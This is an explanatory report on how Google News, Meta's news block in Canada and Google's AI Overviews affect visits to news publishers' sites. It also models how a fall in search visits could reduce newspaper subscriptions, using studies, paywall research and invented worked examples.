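The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency owned by newspapers and broadcasters, let Google News publish its full stories on Google's own pages. Their contract was up for renewal at the end of January 2010, and stories could stay on Google's pages for 30 days. The two companies had not agreed on a new deal, so Google stopped adding AP stories on 23 December 2009 and did not resume for about seven weeks. Yahoo News continued to carry AP stories, so Chiou and Tucker used its readers for comparison.

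After Google News removed agency stories, the odds that someone leaving it went to a news site fell by 28% compared with Yahoo News. The drop is consistent with the stories having made people curious to know more. If people had been reading them instead of going to newspapers' sites, removing them should have sent more readers to newspapers.

Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. Suppose 50 of every 100 people who left Google News went to a news site, which gives odds of 1. A 28% fall lowers the odds to 0.72, or about 42 people in every 100. The 28% figure covers only the next site people visited. It does not mean newspapers lost 28% of their visits, and some readers may have gone to a newspaper later by another route.

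Chiou and Tucker found that the odds were 96% higher in October, after Google had restored the stories, than in January 2010. Undoing a 28% fall takes a rise of only 39%, so something else probably changed during those months as well, which makes the size of the effect less reliable than its direction.

The result is still surprising, because readers could finish an agency story without leaving Google. The likely reason is that these stories were often short versions of reports in member newspapers, and Google listed the longer versions beside them for readers who wanted more detail. AI Overviews leave less reason to click because they combine sources into a complete answer. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) also points out this difference.

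### Are direct visits worth more?

The News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, replied with the reasonable argument that direct and front-page visits are worth more than clicks on single articles. It said the closure in Spain may therefore have helped publishers by bringing readers back to their front pages, and it described the loss of traffic as small and temporary.

The argument about value has some support for large papers. Athey and colleagues note that front pages bring in a large share of advertising income. Suppose a large paper earns two cents per front-page view and one cent per article view. Without Google News, it gets 600 front-page views and 400 article views, and earns $16. With Google News, using the changes in the table above, it gets about 516 front-page views and 480 article views. Its total traffic is almost the same, but it earns about $15.12, or 5.5% less.

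Calzada and Gil, however, found evidence that Spanish news sites' actual advertising revenue fell after Google News closed there. Revenue fell less on front pages than on the pages Google News had linked to, which is consistent with the publishers' argument, but the closure brought no overall gain. Large papers may have done better than average, which would help explain why big Spanish publishers had campaigned for the law while an association of smaller ones opposed it.

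The evidence that the loss was temporary is weak. The News Media Alliance points out that *El País* had 8.5 million monthly visitors in October 2014 and 16.6 million in December 2015. Without a comparison, these figures are little help in judging the closure's effect, since the paper might have grown even faster with Google News. *El País* is also one of Spain's biggest newspapers, and Athey and colleagues' results give no reason to expect its traffic to fall. But their data end in March 2015, so they don't rule out a later recovery among smaller papers.

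### Canada after Facebook and Instagram removed news

Canada is a more recent case, and more links were lost there. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began blocking news for Canadian users on 9 August 2023 in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. Publishers and users had posted most of the news links on these services, unlike on Google News. The block removed posts from both national and local outlets.

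Engagement on Facebook (reactions such as likes, comments and shares) fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, according to *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025), and almost half the local outlets stopped posting within four months. Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *Old News, New Reality* that after a year outlets had not made up the loss on other social media.

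The change in visits to news sites is much harder to establish. Patterson (2024) interviewed Canadian publishers who reported losing traffic and revenue. But Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* shows mixed changes in estimated traffic between June 2023 and June 2024. Traffic fell by 27.8% at the *Toronto Star* and 6.7% at the public broadcaster CBC, but rose by 20.4% at the *National Post*. These before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of Meta's decision from everything else that happened that year, but they suggest that a fall in engagement is a poor guide to the fall in visits.

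Some people worked around the block by posting screenshots of articles. Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta’s news ban in Canada* (2024) describes users sharing the headline and a key paragraph, and occasionally the whole article. A screenshot is worse for a publisher than an aggregator's extract because it has no link to click.

Many Canadians did not notice that news had gone from Facebook and Instagram. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *When journalism is turned off* found that 33% still said they got news from the two platforms in March 2024. The Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026) reports a later survey, in which only 41% of Facebook users knew that news outlets could not post there. Of those who knew, 45% said they visited news sites directly, and about a quarter had either changed nothing or turned away from news. People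 who notice that news is missing are probably more interested in it than most, so the 45% probably overstates how many readers returned to publishers.

The block may not last. In early November, Shankar (2026) reported in *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* that Meta's head of public policy in Canada called the return of news "very likely". Two weeks later, the government would not discuss its talks with the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). If news returns, researchers can check whether visits rise again, which would be better evidence than the fall alone.

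### More visits, but more subscribers?

On balance, Google News brought publishers visits. The Spanish studies are the clearest evidence of this, and the Associated Press case also supports it. None of the economists measured the effect on subscriptions or printed sales. Athey and colleagues only raise the possibility that people who don't notice which paper they are reading on Google News may be less willing to subscribe to it.

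In their data, Google News reduced direct visits to large papers, and direct visitors are probably the most likely to subscribe. A large paper could therefore gain visits overall and still lose subscriptions. Suppose Google News brings it 1,000 extra visits a day but reduces direct visits by 300. If one in 10,000 of the extra visits leads to a subscription, and one in 1,000 of the lost direct visits would have, the paper gains 700 visits a day but ends up with one fewer new subscriber every five days.

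A small regional paper has few direct visits to lose, so an aggregator could bring it more readers than it takes. But many of the readers Google News sent came for a single story, and someone in Madrid who reads one article about a fire in Galicia is unlikely to subscribe to the Galician paper that reported it.

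## AI answers in place of clicks: what is measured so far

Unlike Google News, AI Overviews seem to reduce visits to publishers' sites. A field experiment in early 2026 found that they cut clicks to other websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. A study of Wikipedia found a much smaller loss. Publishers' traffic figures show steep falls in visits from Google, but AI Overviews probably account for only part of them. All of this evidence is about clicks, visits and page views, not subscriptions.

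### From a list of links to a finished answer

To produce an AI Overview, Google runs an ordinary search, and a version of its language model, Gemini, summarizes pages that match the query. Google usually places the summary above the list of results, with links to the pages it cites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, liken this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model works from documents retrieved for each query instead of relying only on its training. Retrieval allows an overview to cover events from the same day.

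Someone might want to know when their city's bus fares are going up. An aggregator shows the headline "Council approves higher bus fares", and the reader has to open the article to learn the date. An AI Overview can give the date and the new price, taken from two or three local reports. Some people will still click to find out why the council approved the increase, but anyone who only wanted the date doesn't need to.

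Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026. The typical overview cited eight pages, and about 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used another language model to check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, conflicted with about 4%, and did not mention the other 7%. So people who read only the overview usually get what the sources reported.

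Fewer than 1% of the cited pages had a paywall, although this count may miss paywalls that allow some free articles. Paid newspapers could still be harmed, because a free site can retell the facts of a subscriber-only story and an AI overview can then cite that site.

### Hiding AI Overviews at random

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured the effect on clicks by hiding the overviews from some participants and not from others. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to install a Chrome extension on their desktop computers. The extension recorded each person's searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

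It also randomly assigned the 1,065 participants to three groups. A control group of 396 used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it sent all searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search service.

Random assignment separates the effect of an overview from the effect of the query, which most other studies have trouble doing. Google shows overviews mainly for certain kinds of query, and people who ask a simple factual question may click less whether or not they see one. The extension recorded when Google had produced an overview, even when the extension hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. More than 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change to their search results or were unsure, so they probably didn't click differently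 because they had guessed the purpose of the study.

The paper's June 2026 revision covers 68,089 searches, and Google produced an overview for about 41% of them, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Searches that produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside site | 73% | 54% |

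Overviews reduced clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and increased the share of searches with no such click by 34.5%. These effects were 38% and 33% in the April draft. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

The 39.8% is a net loss, because the researchers counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page, including the overview's citations. Agarwal and Sen write in a later article that those citations supplied only about 8% of all clicks. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the highest-ranked ordinary results.

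Almost all of the loss came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page, which is where more than 87% of overviews appeared. Hiding overviews that appeared lower down made no measurable difference, but Google chooses the position, so those may have been different kinds of query. The loss was clear for informational queries, which made up 71% of searches. For searches meant to reach a particular website, such as typing in a newspaper's name, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

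Overviews did not measurably change how often people searched or clicked on sponsored links. People who clicked through to a site were no more likely to stay there if they had seen an overview. Overviews reduced visits to websites but did not measurably improve people's ratings of Google, which were about 4 out of 5 for both overall satisfaction and information quality with or without them.

AI Mode seems to reduce clicks further. People using it made 0.36 clicks per search, against 0.53 in the control group across all searches. But many dropped out or found a way around the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual. Survey answers suggest a smaller drop. *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) reports an Ipsos poll in which 37% of people said they would click on a news or media link in AI Mode, compared with 41% in conventional Google search and 26% in ChatGPT. These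 are stated intentions, so the recorded clicks are better evidence.

The 39.8% loss applies only to searches with an overview, so the effect on all search traffic is smaller. In the April draft, the control group made 0.52 clicks per search overall, 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by the group without overviews. Part of that gap comes from searches that never had an overview, where the groups differed slightly by chance. The clicks lost on searches with overviews amount to about 13% of each person's clicks over the two weeks.

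The experiment covered only desktop computers and included every type of website, not news in particular. It lasted two weeks, too short to show whether people gradually lose the habit of visiting websites. Still, it is the best evidence available that AI Overviews themselves cause people to click less.

### Wikipedia in English, German and French

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan studied a single publisher, Wikipedia, over a longer period. They used monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore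 compared about half a million English articles with the German versions of the same articles, and did the same for French.

The average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, so it kept 84.3% of them. The average German article went from 624 to 557 and kept 89.2%. The estimated effect comes from dividing one by the other:

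0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

English articles lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to German ones and 4.8% relative to French ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the loss from AI Overviews at almost 16%, about three times as much.

The method assumes that, without AI Overviews, search visits to the different editions would have risen and fallen together. The researchers found no sign of an earlier break when they pretended that overviews had arrived in March 2024. But the result would no longer be statistically significant if the English and German editions had drifted apart after May for other reasons by more than about 40% of the largest such change before May. The estimated loss also depends on the comparison. It was 16.5% against Japanese articles over a shorter period, and Xu and colleagues cite a figure of about 15% from an earlier version of the study.

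The Wikipedia estimate looks far smaller than the experiment's 39.8% partly because it includes readers who saw no overviews and searches that produced none. If all the lost visits had come from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. That is at the low end of the experiment's range for all searches, even though overviews were probably less common in 2024. Wikipedia is also an imperfect stand-in for a newspaper, since it is free and consists largely of settled facts, which AI answers can summarise most easily.

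*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used Pew Research Center browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025, and also found that people clicked less often when Google showed an AI Overview. Overviews appeared for about 18% of searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to a results page without an overview, compared with 8% of visits to a page with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages with one.

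Pew controlled for the length and form of each query but could not rule out other differences between queries that trigger an AI overview and those that do not. It also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some pages may have changed. PPC Land reports that Google called the study's method flawed and its set of queries skewed. The later experiment avoided the main problem with Pew's comparison and still found a large loss of clicks.

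### How far publishers' traffic has fallen

The most widely cited industry figures come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. According to its annual publisher playbook, Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*).

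Chartbeat's other data are consistent with this. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reports that search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, points out that a lower share does not by itself mean fewer page views from search, because other sources may have grown. But Rijo also reports that overall traffic held steady. If it did not change at all, page views from search fell by about 43%.

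The losses are larger for smaller publishers. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports a 60% fall in search traffic for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and a 22% fall for those with more than 100,000. In Spain, by contrast, smaller publishers gained the most from Google News.

In Britain, the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, commissioned a study of eight large publishing groups. The AOP's Richard Reeves reports in a comment article that their referrals from Google Search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025 (Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). News publishers lost about 5%, while consumer and business titles lost 18%. Guides and how-to articles lost more than 20%, but opinion pieces gained 4%.

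The headline forecast assumes that traffic keeps falling 7.1% every quarter, which would leave about 52% of it after nine quarters. A single change between two quarters is weak support for this because it doesn't account for seasonal changes. Travel articles gained 22% and sports articles 37% over the same period, probably more because of what people look for in spring than because of anything Google did.

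Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites, supplies two more series. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), an Axios article, shows that American visits to top news sites fell by about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. That series covers roughly 100 sites and counts visits from every source, not just search, according to *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The second series, for the 50 largest American news sites, shows search visits down 42% from July 2024 and total visits down 37%. CNN's search visits fell by 61% over the two years to July 2026, from 124.4 million a month to 48.4 million, according to an analysis by the trade magazine Press Gazette cited in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

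| Series | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat | Google Search referrals, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| AOP | Google Search referrals, eight UK groups | First to second quarter of 2025 | −7.1% |
| Similarweb | All US visits, about 100 news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |
| Similarweb | Search visits, 50 largest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | −42% |

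AI services send few visitors to replace these losses. They supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 American sites, and less than 1% of page views across Chartbeat's network, even after page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year. If a publisher gets 20 of every 100 page views from search and its search traffic falls by 40%, it loses 8 page views and gets less than one from chatbots.

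### Other causes of the decline

The starting month affects several of these figures. The United States elected a president in November 2024, so that month is a high starting point for any series on American news. Chartbeat data on more than 2,500 sites, reported by Library Learning Space (2026), show that Google Search referrals fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but by only 21% since May 2023, so referrals must have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The 40% fall is harder to explain this way, because it compares July 2025 with July 2026, which included the end of the football World Cup.

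Publishers also lost visits that AI Overviews could not have taken. If search supplied 30% of visits to the 50 largest American sites in July 2024, a 42% fall in search visits and a 37% fall overall imply that visits from other sources fell by about 35%. Some of those readers may have switched to a chatbot, but they could also have lost interest in the news after the election or stopped seeing it on social media. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) mentions Facebook giving news less prominence and changes to Google's ranking that showed fewer news sites.

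Some of the decline began before AI Overviews. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that direct visits and searches for publishers by name had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. Visits to the top million websites also fell by 12% between 2022 and 2026, although 24% more people were online, according to figures from the research company SparkToro cited in Rijo (2026), *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*. Possible reasons include apps, AI answers and unusually heavy web use during the pandemic.

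A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews could explain about a quarter of the 40% fall Chartbeat recorded. Overviews appeared for 18% of searches in Pew's data from March 2025 and 41% in the experiment in early 2026. If each overview removes 39.8% of clicks, searches that would produce 100 clicks without overviews produce about 93 at the lower rate and 84 at the higher one. The drop from 93 to 84 is a fall of about 10%. Even if Google had shown an overview on every search by July 2026, the fall would have been about 35%.

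This calculation could understate AI's part in the decline. The two samples of searches differ, overviews may have a larger effect on phones, and the calculation leaves out AI Mode and people who now ask a chatbot instead of using Google. But the 40% figure does not measure the effect of AI Overviews.

Total traffic has fallen much less than search traffic at Chartbeat's publishers. Their average weekly page views fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion, which Chartbeat considers normal for a year with fewer major elections. Readers also moved between pages on the same site more often, so page views can hold steady while fewer people visit. This may partly explain why Chartbeat's totals look healthier than Similarweb's, which count visits.

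### Google's reply

Liz Reid, who leads Google's search product, has defended AI Overviews by saying that they lead to "higher-quality clicks", with longer visits and more intention to buy. Nick Fox, another Google executive, questioned the studies showing lower traffic and said the web was thriving, according to PPC Land. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* notes that Google has also claimed total organic clicks are stable.

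The experiment tests the claim about quality fairly directly. If overviews mainly removed visits by people who would have glanced at a page and left, the remaining visitors should stay longer on average. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people went back to the search results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they spent on the page. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. Agarwal and Sen did not measure purchases or subscriptions, so the experiment does not test the part of the claim about buying.

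Total traffic could hold steady if overviews encouraged people to search more. In the April draft, clicks per search were 19% lower with overviews, so people would have had to search about 23% more often to make up the difference. The researchers found no significant change in the number of searches, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large increase. Clicks per person are more informative because they include clicks from any additional searches. On searches that produced an overview, people who could see it averaged about 16 clicks to outside sites in two weeks, compared with more than 23 for people who could not.

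Google's claim about total clicks could still be true if more people use its search engine each year, or use it for other reasons. It could also hold for the web as a whole while news publishers lose visits, because clicks may have moved to shops, forums or video sites. Chartbeat's figures contradict it only for the publishers Chartbeat measures.

### Are news searches different?

Google says it holds back AI overviews on sensitive and rapidly evolving topics, which should protect some news. Soon after their launch in 2024, overviews appeared on 0.1% of news-related results, according to Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google's AI-generated search results*. They are now much more common. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending queries and found overviews on 13.7% of them.

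The rate was lower for politics (7.5%) and for law and government (9.6%), but it was 26.2% for business and finance, 26.6% for health and 39.9% for science, all of which newspapers also cover. The rate varied even more with the form of the query. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word, such as "how" or "why", and for 9.5% of the rest.

Overviews sometimes appear even during major events. On 2 April, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission around the Moon, they appeared on 32.1% of that day's trending queries. The sample is less representative of everyday news searches, because half the queries were about sport and many were only two words long. This mix may also explain why its overall rate is far below the 41% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which recorded whatever people searched for.

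If each AI overview removes the same share of clicks from news searches as from other searches, a publisher would lose about 3% of its search visits on politics, 10% on business and 16% on science. The AOP's figures loosely fit this pattern: business and finance articles lost 23% of their Google referrals, and political articles lost 7%. Breaking political news therefore appears safer than explanatory articles, which answer the questions people are most likely to type in full.

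### Why links added visits and answers remove them

The visits formula subtracts the visits a new service replaces from the extra visits it sends. The table shows the results for Google News and AI Overviews on the same scale, where 100 is a publisher's traffic without the service.

| Service and study | Traffic measured | Without the service | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, Athey and colleagues | Page views by Google News users | 100 | 110 |
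| Google News, Calzada and Gil | All visits to Spanish news sites | 100 | 109 to 116 |
| AI Overviews, Agarwal and Sen | Clicks from searches with an overview | 100 | 60 |
| AI Overviews, Agarwal and Sen | Clicks from all searches | 100 | 81 to 87 |
| AI Overviews, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Search visits to English Wikipedia | 100 | 95 |

For searches with an overview, the experiment gives a rough idea of both parts of the formula. If citations supply 8% of the 60 remaining clicks, they account for about 5, and ordinary results for the other 55. The change is then:

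5 − 45 = −40

Even this overstates the traffic the overview adds, since some people who clicked on a citation would otherwise have clicked on the same site in the ordinary results.

The effects have opposite signs partly because an AI Overview satisfies more readers than a headline does, and partly because of what readers would use instead. When Google News closed in Spain, its users found only some of their usual news elsewhere, so its links had been bringing publishers extra visits. When the browser extension hid an AI Overview, people still had a page of ordinary search links, which were already sending publishers most of the visits an overview could have added.

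Sites that rarely appear near the top of ordinary search results have more to gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study which found that comments and the number of commenters on Reddit rose after AI Overviews arrived. They suggest that Reddit may have benefited because overviews often cite it, although it does not usually rank among the first ordinary results.

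## How lost visits become lost subscriptions

When an AI answer replaces a visit, the publisher loses a subscription only if that visit would eventually have led someone to pay. Most visits don't lead to a subscription, so a newspaper can lose many search visits but few new subscribers. The loss is larger if search supplies most sign-ups, or if future regular readers first find the paper through search. No study appears to have measured generative AI's effect on subscriptions. The best evidence comes from research on paywalls, some of which measures payment as well as reading.

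### From first visit to renewal

Suppose someone searches for news about a strike at the local hospital and clicks on a newspaper's report. After a few visits, the site may show a registration wall, where the reader has to create a free account with an email address. Later the reader reaches the paywall, which offers a subscription, usually at a low introductory price. If the reader subscribes, the price later rises, and the subscription renews every month until the reader cancels.

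A hard paywall lets only subscribers read. *Digital Paywall Design* (Aral and Dhillon, 2020) gives the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* as examples. A metered paywall limits the number of free articles in each period. An adaptive paywall varies with the visitor, for example by allowing fewer free articles to people who seem likely to subscribe. Some publishers charge only for certain articles. Some let people who arrive from search engines or social media read past the limit, as the *New York Times* did in 2013.

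*What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) describes a metered paywall using four years of records from a daily newspaper in a large American city. The newspaper allowed two to four free articles in any 30- or 60-day period, and changed these limits several times. Its home page did not count towards the limit, and readers could not see how many articles they had left. Those who reached the limit and declined to subscribe went back to the home page. About half of those who subscribed were still subscribed one month after the introductory price ended, and more than a quarter after six months.

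A paper with a meter shows its subscription offer when a reader goes over a monthly limit of free articles. If the limit is three, someone who opens four articles a month, two of them through Google, sees the offer on the fourth. If an AI answer replaces one of those Google visits, the same person opens only three articles and doesn't see the offer. The paper can lower its limit to two, but new readers then have less chance to find out whether they like the paper.

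### What readers do at the paywall

The University of Notre Dame's *Subscription required?* summarises a study of 209.2 million page views at a major American newspaper. When readers hit the paywall, 59.2% left the site immediately, about 18% moved to free content, and about 10% got around the paywall. Only about 0.2% subscribed on the spot.

The newspaper switched between three and four free articles during the year. This let Vamsi Kanuri and his colleagues compare readers whom the paywall stopped at their third article with similar readers who could still open theirs. The blocked readers were 84 times more likely to subscribe, but the base rate was very low. If two in 1,000 blocked readers subscribed, only about one in 42,000 of the others did. Hardly anyone subscribes without running into a paywall, and a person who reads one article a month through Google will not reach a limit of three.

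Martin and colleagues also sorted non-subscribers into three groups by how much they had read recently. Among people who hit the paywall, the middle group subscribed 69 times as often as the lightest readers, and the heaviest readers subscribed 105 times as often as the lightest. The most popular articles drew a larger share of light readers, and a smaller share of the people who hit the paywall on those articles subscribed. If AI answers mainly remove visits by light readers, few sign-ups will be lost at first.

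### Fewer visits can mean more subscribers

Publishers have often given up visits in exchange for subscriptions. In July 2010, the American company Gannett put paywalls on the websites of three local newspapers and charged $9.95 a month or $2 a day. In *Paywalls and the Demand for News*, Chiou and Tucker (2013) compared these sites with Gannett's others and found that visits fell by 51% overall and by 99% among people aged 18 to 24.

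Other studies found smaller losses. Streyczek (2025) estimates that paywalls reduced page views at American newspapers by 25% to 30%. *Paywalls and the Demand for Online News*, by Steen, Skjeret and Wyndham, estimates that paywalls reduced demand in Norway by 9% to 11% in the long run. All three studies measured reading, so they cannot show whether the new subscriptions were worth the lost visits.

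Two studies of the New York Times come closer. In *Paywalls*, Pattabhiramaiah, Sriram and Manchanda (2018) compared the Times with a weighted mix of five other newspapers and estimated that its 2011 paywall reduced the number of visitors to its site by 16.8%. Heavy readers cut back most, probably because they were the ones who reached the limit on free articles. But print readership was 1% to 4% higher than it would have been without the paywall, mainly because a print subscription included free access to the website.

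Aral and Dhillon studied a change to the paper's mobile app in June 2013. Until then, nonsubscribers had unlimited access to top news and videos but couldn't open anything else. After the change, they could read three articles a day from any section. Total reading on the app and website fell by 9.9%, while subscriptions rose by 31% during the seven-month study. The extra subscription income exceeded the lost advertising income by more than $230,000. The 31% is less certain than the 9.9% because Aral and Dhillon had no natural comparison group for subscriptions, so they compared readers who ran into the new limits with readers who did not.

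Free reading can also bring in subscribers. INFORMS's *Does Relaxing Paywall Access Help or Hurt Digital News Subscriptions?* (2023) describes a study of a large news organisation that suspended its paywall during major events, including a blizzard and the presidential election in 2016. More people visited while the paywall was suspended, and they were more likely to subscribe once it returned.

These findings are compatible because free articles let people discover whether a newspaper is worth paying for, and the paywall then presents a subscription offer. A publisher that tightens its paywall loses visits but shows the offer to more people. An AI answer can replace the visit, so the reader sees neither the article nor the offer. The subscription gains from paywalls therefore give little reassurance about visits lost to AI.

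### How a fall in sign-ups reaches the subscriber total

The number of new subscribers depends on how many people visit from each source and how readily they subscribe:

new subscribers = search visits × their conversion rate + other visits × their conversion rate

The total number of subscribers stops changing when as many people cancel each month as sign up. If a constant share of subscribers cancels every month, that point is:

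long-run subscribers = monthly sign-ups / monthly churn

A hypothetical newspaper gets 4 million search visits a month, of which 0.05% lead to a subscription, and 6 million other visits, of which 0.2% do. Search brings in 2,000 new subscribers a month, and other visits bring in 12,000. If 3% of subscribers cancel each month, the total levels off at 14,000 / 0.03, or about 467,000 subscribers.

If search visits fall by 40%, search brings in only 1,200 new subscribers a month. Total monthly sign-ups fall to 13,200, and the number of subscribers eventually falls to 440,000. The newspaper loses 16% of its visits but, in the long run, less than 6% of its subscribers.

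The table compares it with a second invented paper that has the same total visits, conversion rates and churn, but gets 9 million of its 10 million visits from search.

| Invented example | Mostly other visits | Mostly search visits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups a month before the fall | 14,000 | 6,500 |
| Sign-ups a month after the fall | 13,200 | 4,700 |
| Long-run subscribers before | 467,000 | 217,000 |
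| Long-run subscribers after | 440,000 | 157,000 |
| Change in long-run subscribers | −6% | −28% |
| Change if half of other visitors first came through search | −23% | −34% |

The second paper loses more because search supplied 69% of its sign-ups, compared with 14% at the first. Each paper's percentage loss of subscribers is its search share multiplied by the 40% fall in search visits.

The last row accounts for search visitors who may later start visiting the paper directly. It assumes that half of non-search visits come from people who first found the paper through search, and that these visits also eventually fall by 40%. The first paper's loss is then four times as large, because the visits that disappear later are the ones most likely to lead to subscriptions.

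Some evidence suggests that casual visitors become subscribers years later, though the share who do is unknown. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the French newspaper *Le Monde*, said in an interview that young people who find the paper on social networks move to its app and subscribe a few years later (Brooker, 2026, *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*).

Even the direct loss takes time to appear. A year after search visits fell, the first paper would still have about 458,500 subscribers, and less than a third of that loss would have happened.

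New subscribers are more likely to cancel than established ones, so churn is not constant in practice. At a constant 3% a month, 83% of subscribers would remain after six months. Far fewer stayed six months beyond the introductory period at the newspaper Martin and colleagues studied. The percentage losses in the table still hold if subscribers who come through search stay as long as the rest, but the losses are smaller if they cancel sooner.

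Many newspapers may be closer to the first example than the second. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) reports an August 2026 poll in which two-thirds of newspaper executives said Google search supplied a third or less of their traffic. A similar share expected search referrals to fall by at least 25% over the next year. But search's share of traffic can differ widely from its share of sign-ups.

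### Do visitors from chatbots subscribe more often?

Real conversion rates by traffic source are scarce. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* gives some, based on one month of data from more than 1,200 publisher and news sites.

| Source of visit | Subscription rate | Sign-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 1.34% | 1.66% |
| Search | 0.55% | 0.15% |
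| Direct | 0.41% | 0.13% |
| Social media | 0.37% | 0.46% |

Microsoft calls these click-through rates, so they may count clicks on a subscription button as well as completed payments. Microsoft also owns Copilot, the chatbot whose visitors had the highest subscription rate.

The low rate for direct visits is surprising, because Kanuri and his colleagues found that direct visitors were much more likely than search visitors to stay on the site after hitting a paywall. Many direct visitors probably subscribe already, which lowers the rate. If search visits do convert better than direct ones, the first invented paper would lose more sign-ups from a fall in search visits than it seemed. With Microsoft's rates for search and direct visits, it would lose 19% of its sign-ups if search visits fell 40%, instead of 6%.

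Chatbots would replace only a small part of that loss. At Microsoft's rates, the newspaper would lose 8,800 new subscriptions a month from search. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of traffic in Microsoft's data, but even at 1% they would send the newspaper 100,000 visitors a month, of whom 1,340 would subscribe.

Other evidence on visitors from chatbots is mixed. Dreyfus told Brooker that a *Le Monde* story is 20 times as likely to win a paying subscriber when it appears on ChatGPT as when it appears on Facebook, and 50 times as likely as when it appears on Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. *Le Monde* has a licensing deal with ChatGPT's owner, OpenAI, and Dreyfus gave no comparison with ordinary search or direct visits. Owens reports in *Do AI chatbots send higher quality traffic to publishers?* that 9% of ChatGPT visitors signed up for his free newsletter, compared with 2.5% of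 Google search visitors. His figures cover only one newsletter and don't measure paid subscriptions.

By contrast, Digiday's *How AI search is changing publisher visibility* cites data from the marketing company BrightEdge showing "near-zero" direct conversions from AI search. The largest study, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, examined 973 online shops and found that visitors from ChatGPT bought something less often than visitors from every other source except paid social media. The rate was rising, but visitors from ordinary search were still about 13% more likely to buy. This ranking may not hold for news subscriptions, which are a different kind of purchase.

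A newspaper's conversion rate can also rise while it gains fewer subscribers. Suppose 1,000 people would have clicked through from Google to a newspaper, and five of them would have subscribed. A chatbot fully answers 950 of them and sends the other 50 to the newspaper, where three subscribe. The conversion rate rises from 0.5% to 6%, but the newspaper gains two fewer subscribers.

### Replacing search with direct contact

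Publishers are trying to reach readers without depending on Google. In *How The Wall Street Journal is strategizing for ‘Google zero’* (Guaglione, 2025), Ed Hyatt, who runs search strategy for the *Journal*'s newsroom, said, "Not every click is equal". He said the aim should be to bring people into the publisher's own ecosystem.

Registration is one way to do this, because an email address lets a publisher contact a reader who isn't ready to pay. Guaglione (2026), in *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls*, reports that the technology site The Verge planned to make some readers register from late October 2026. It was considering selecting those readers based on which service had referred them, which would make the wall adaptive. Guaglione notes that asking readers to register can also drive them away.

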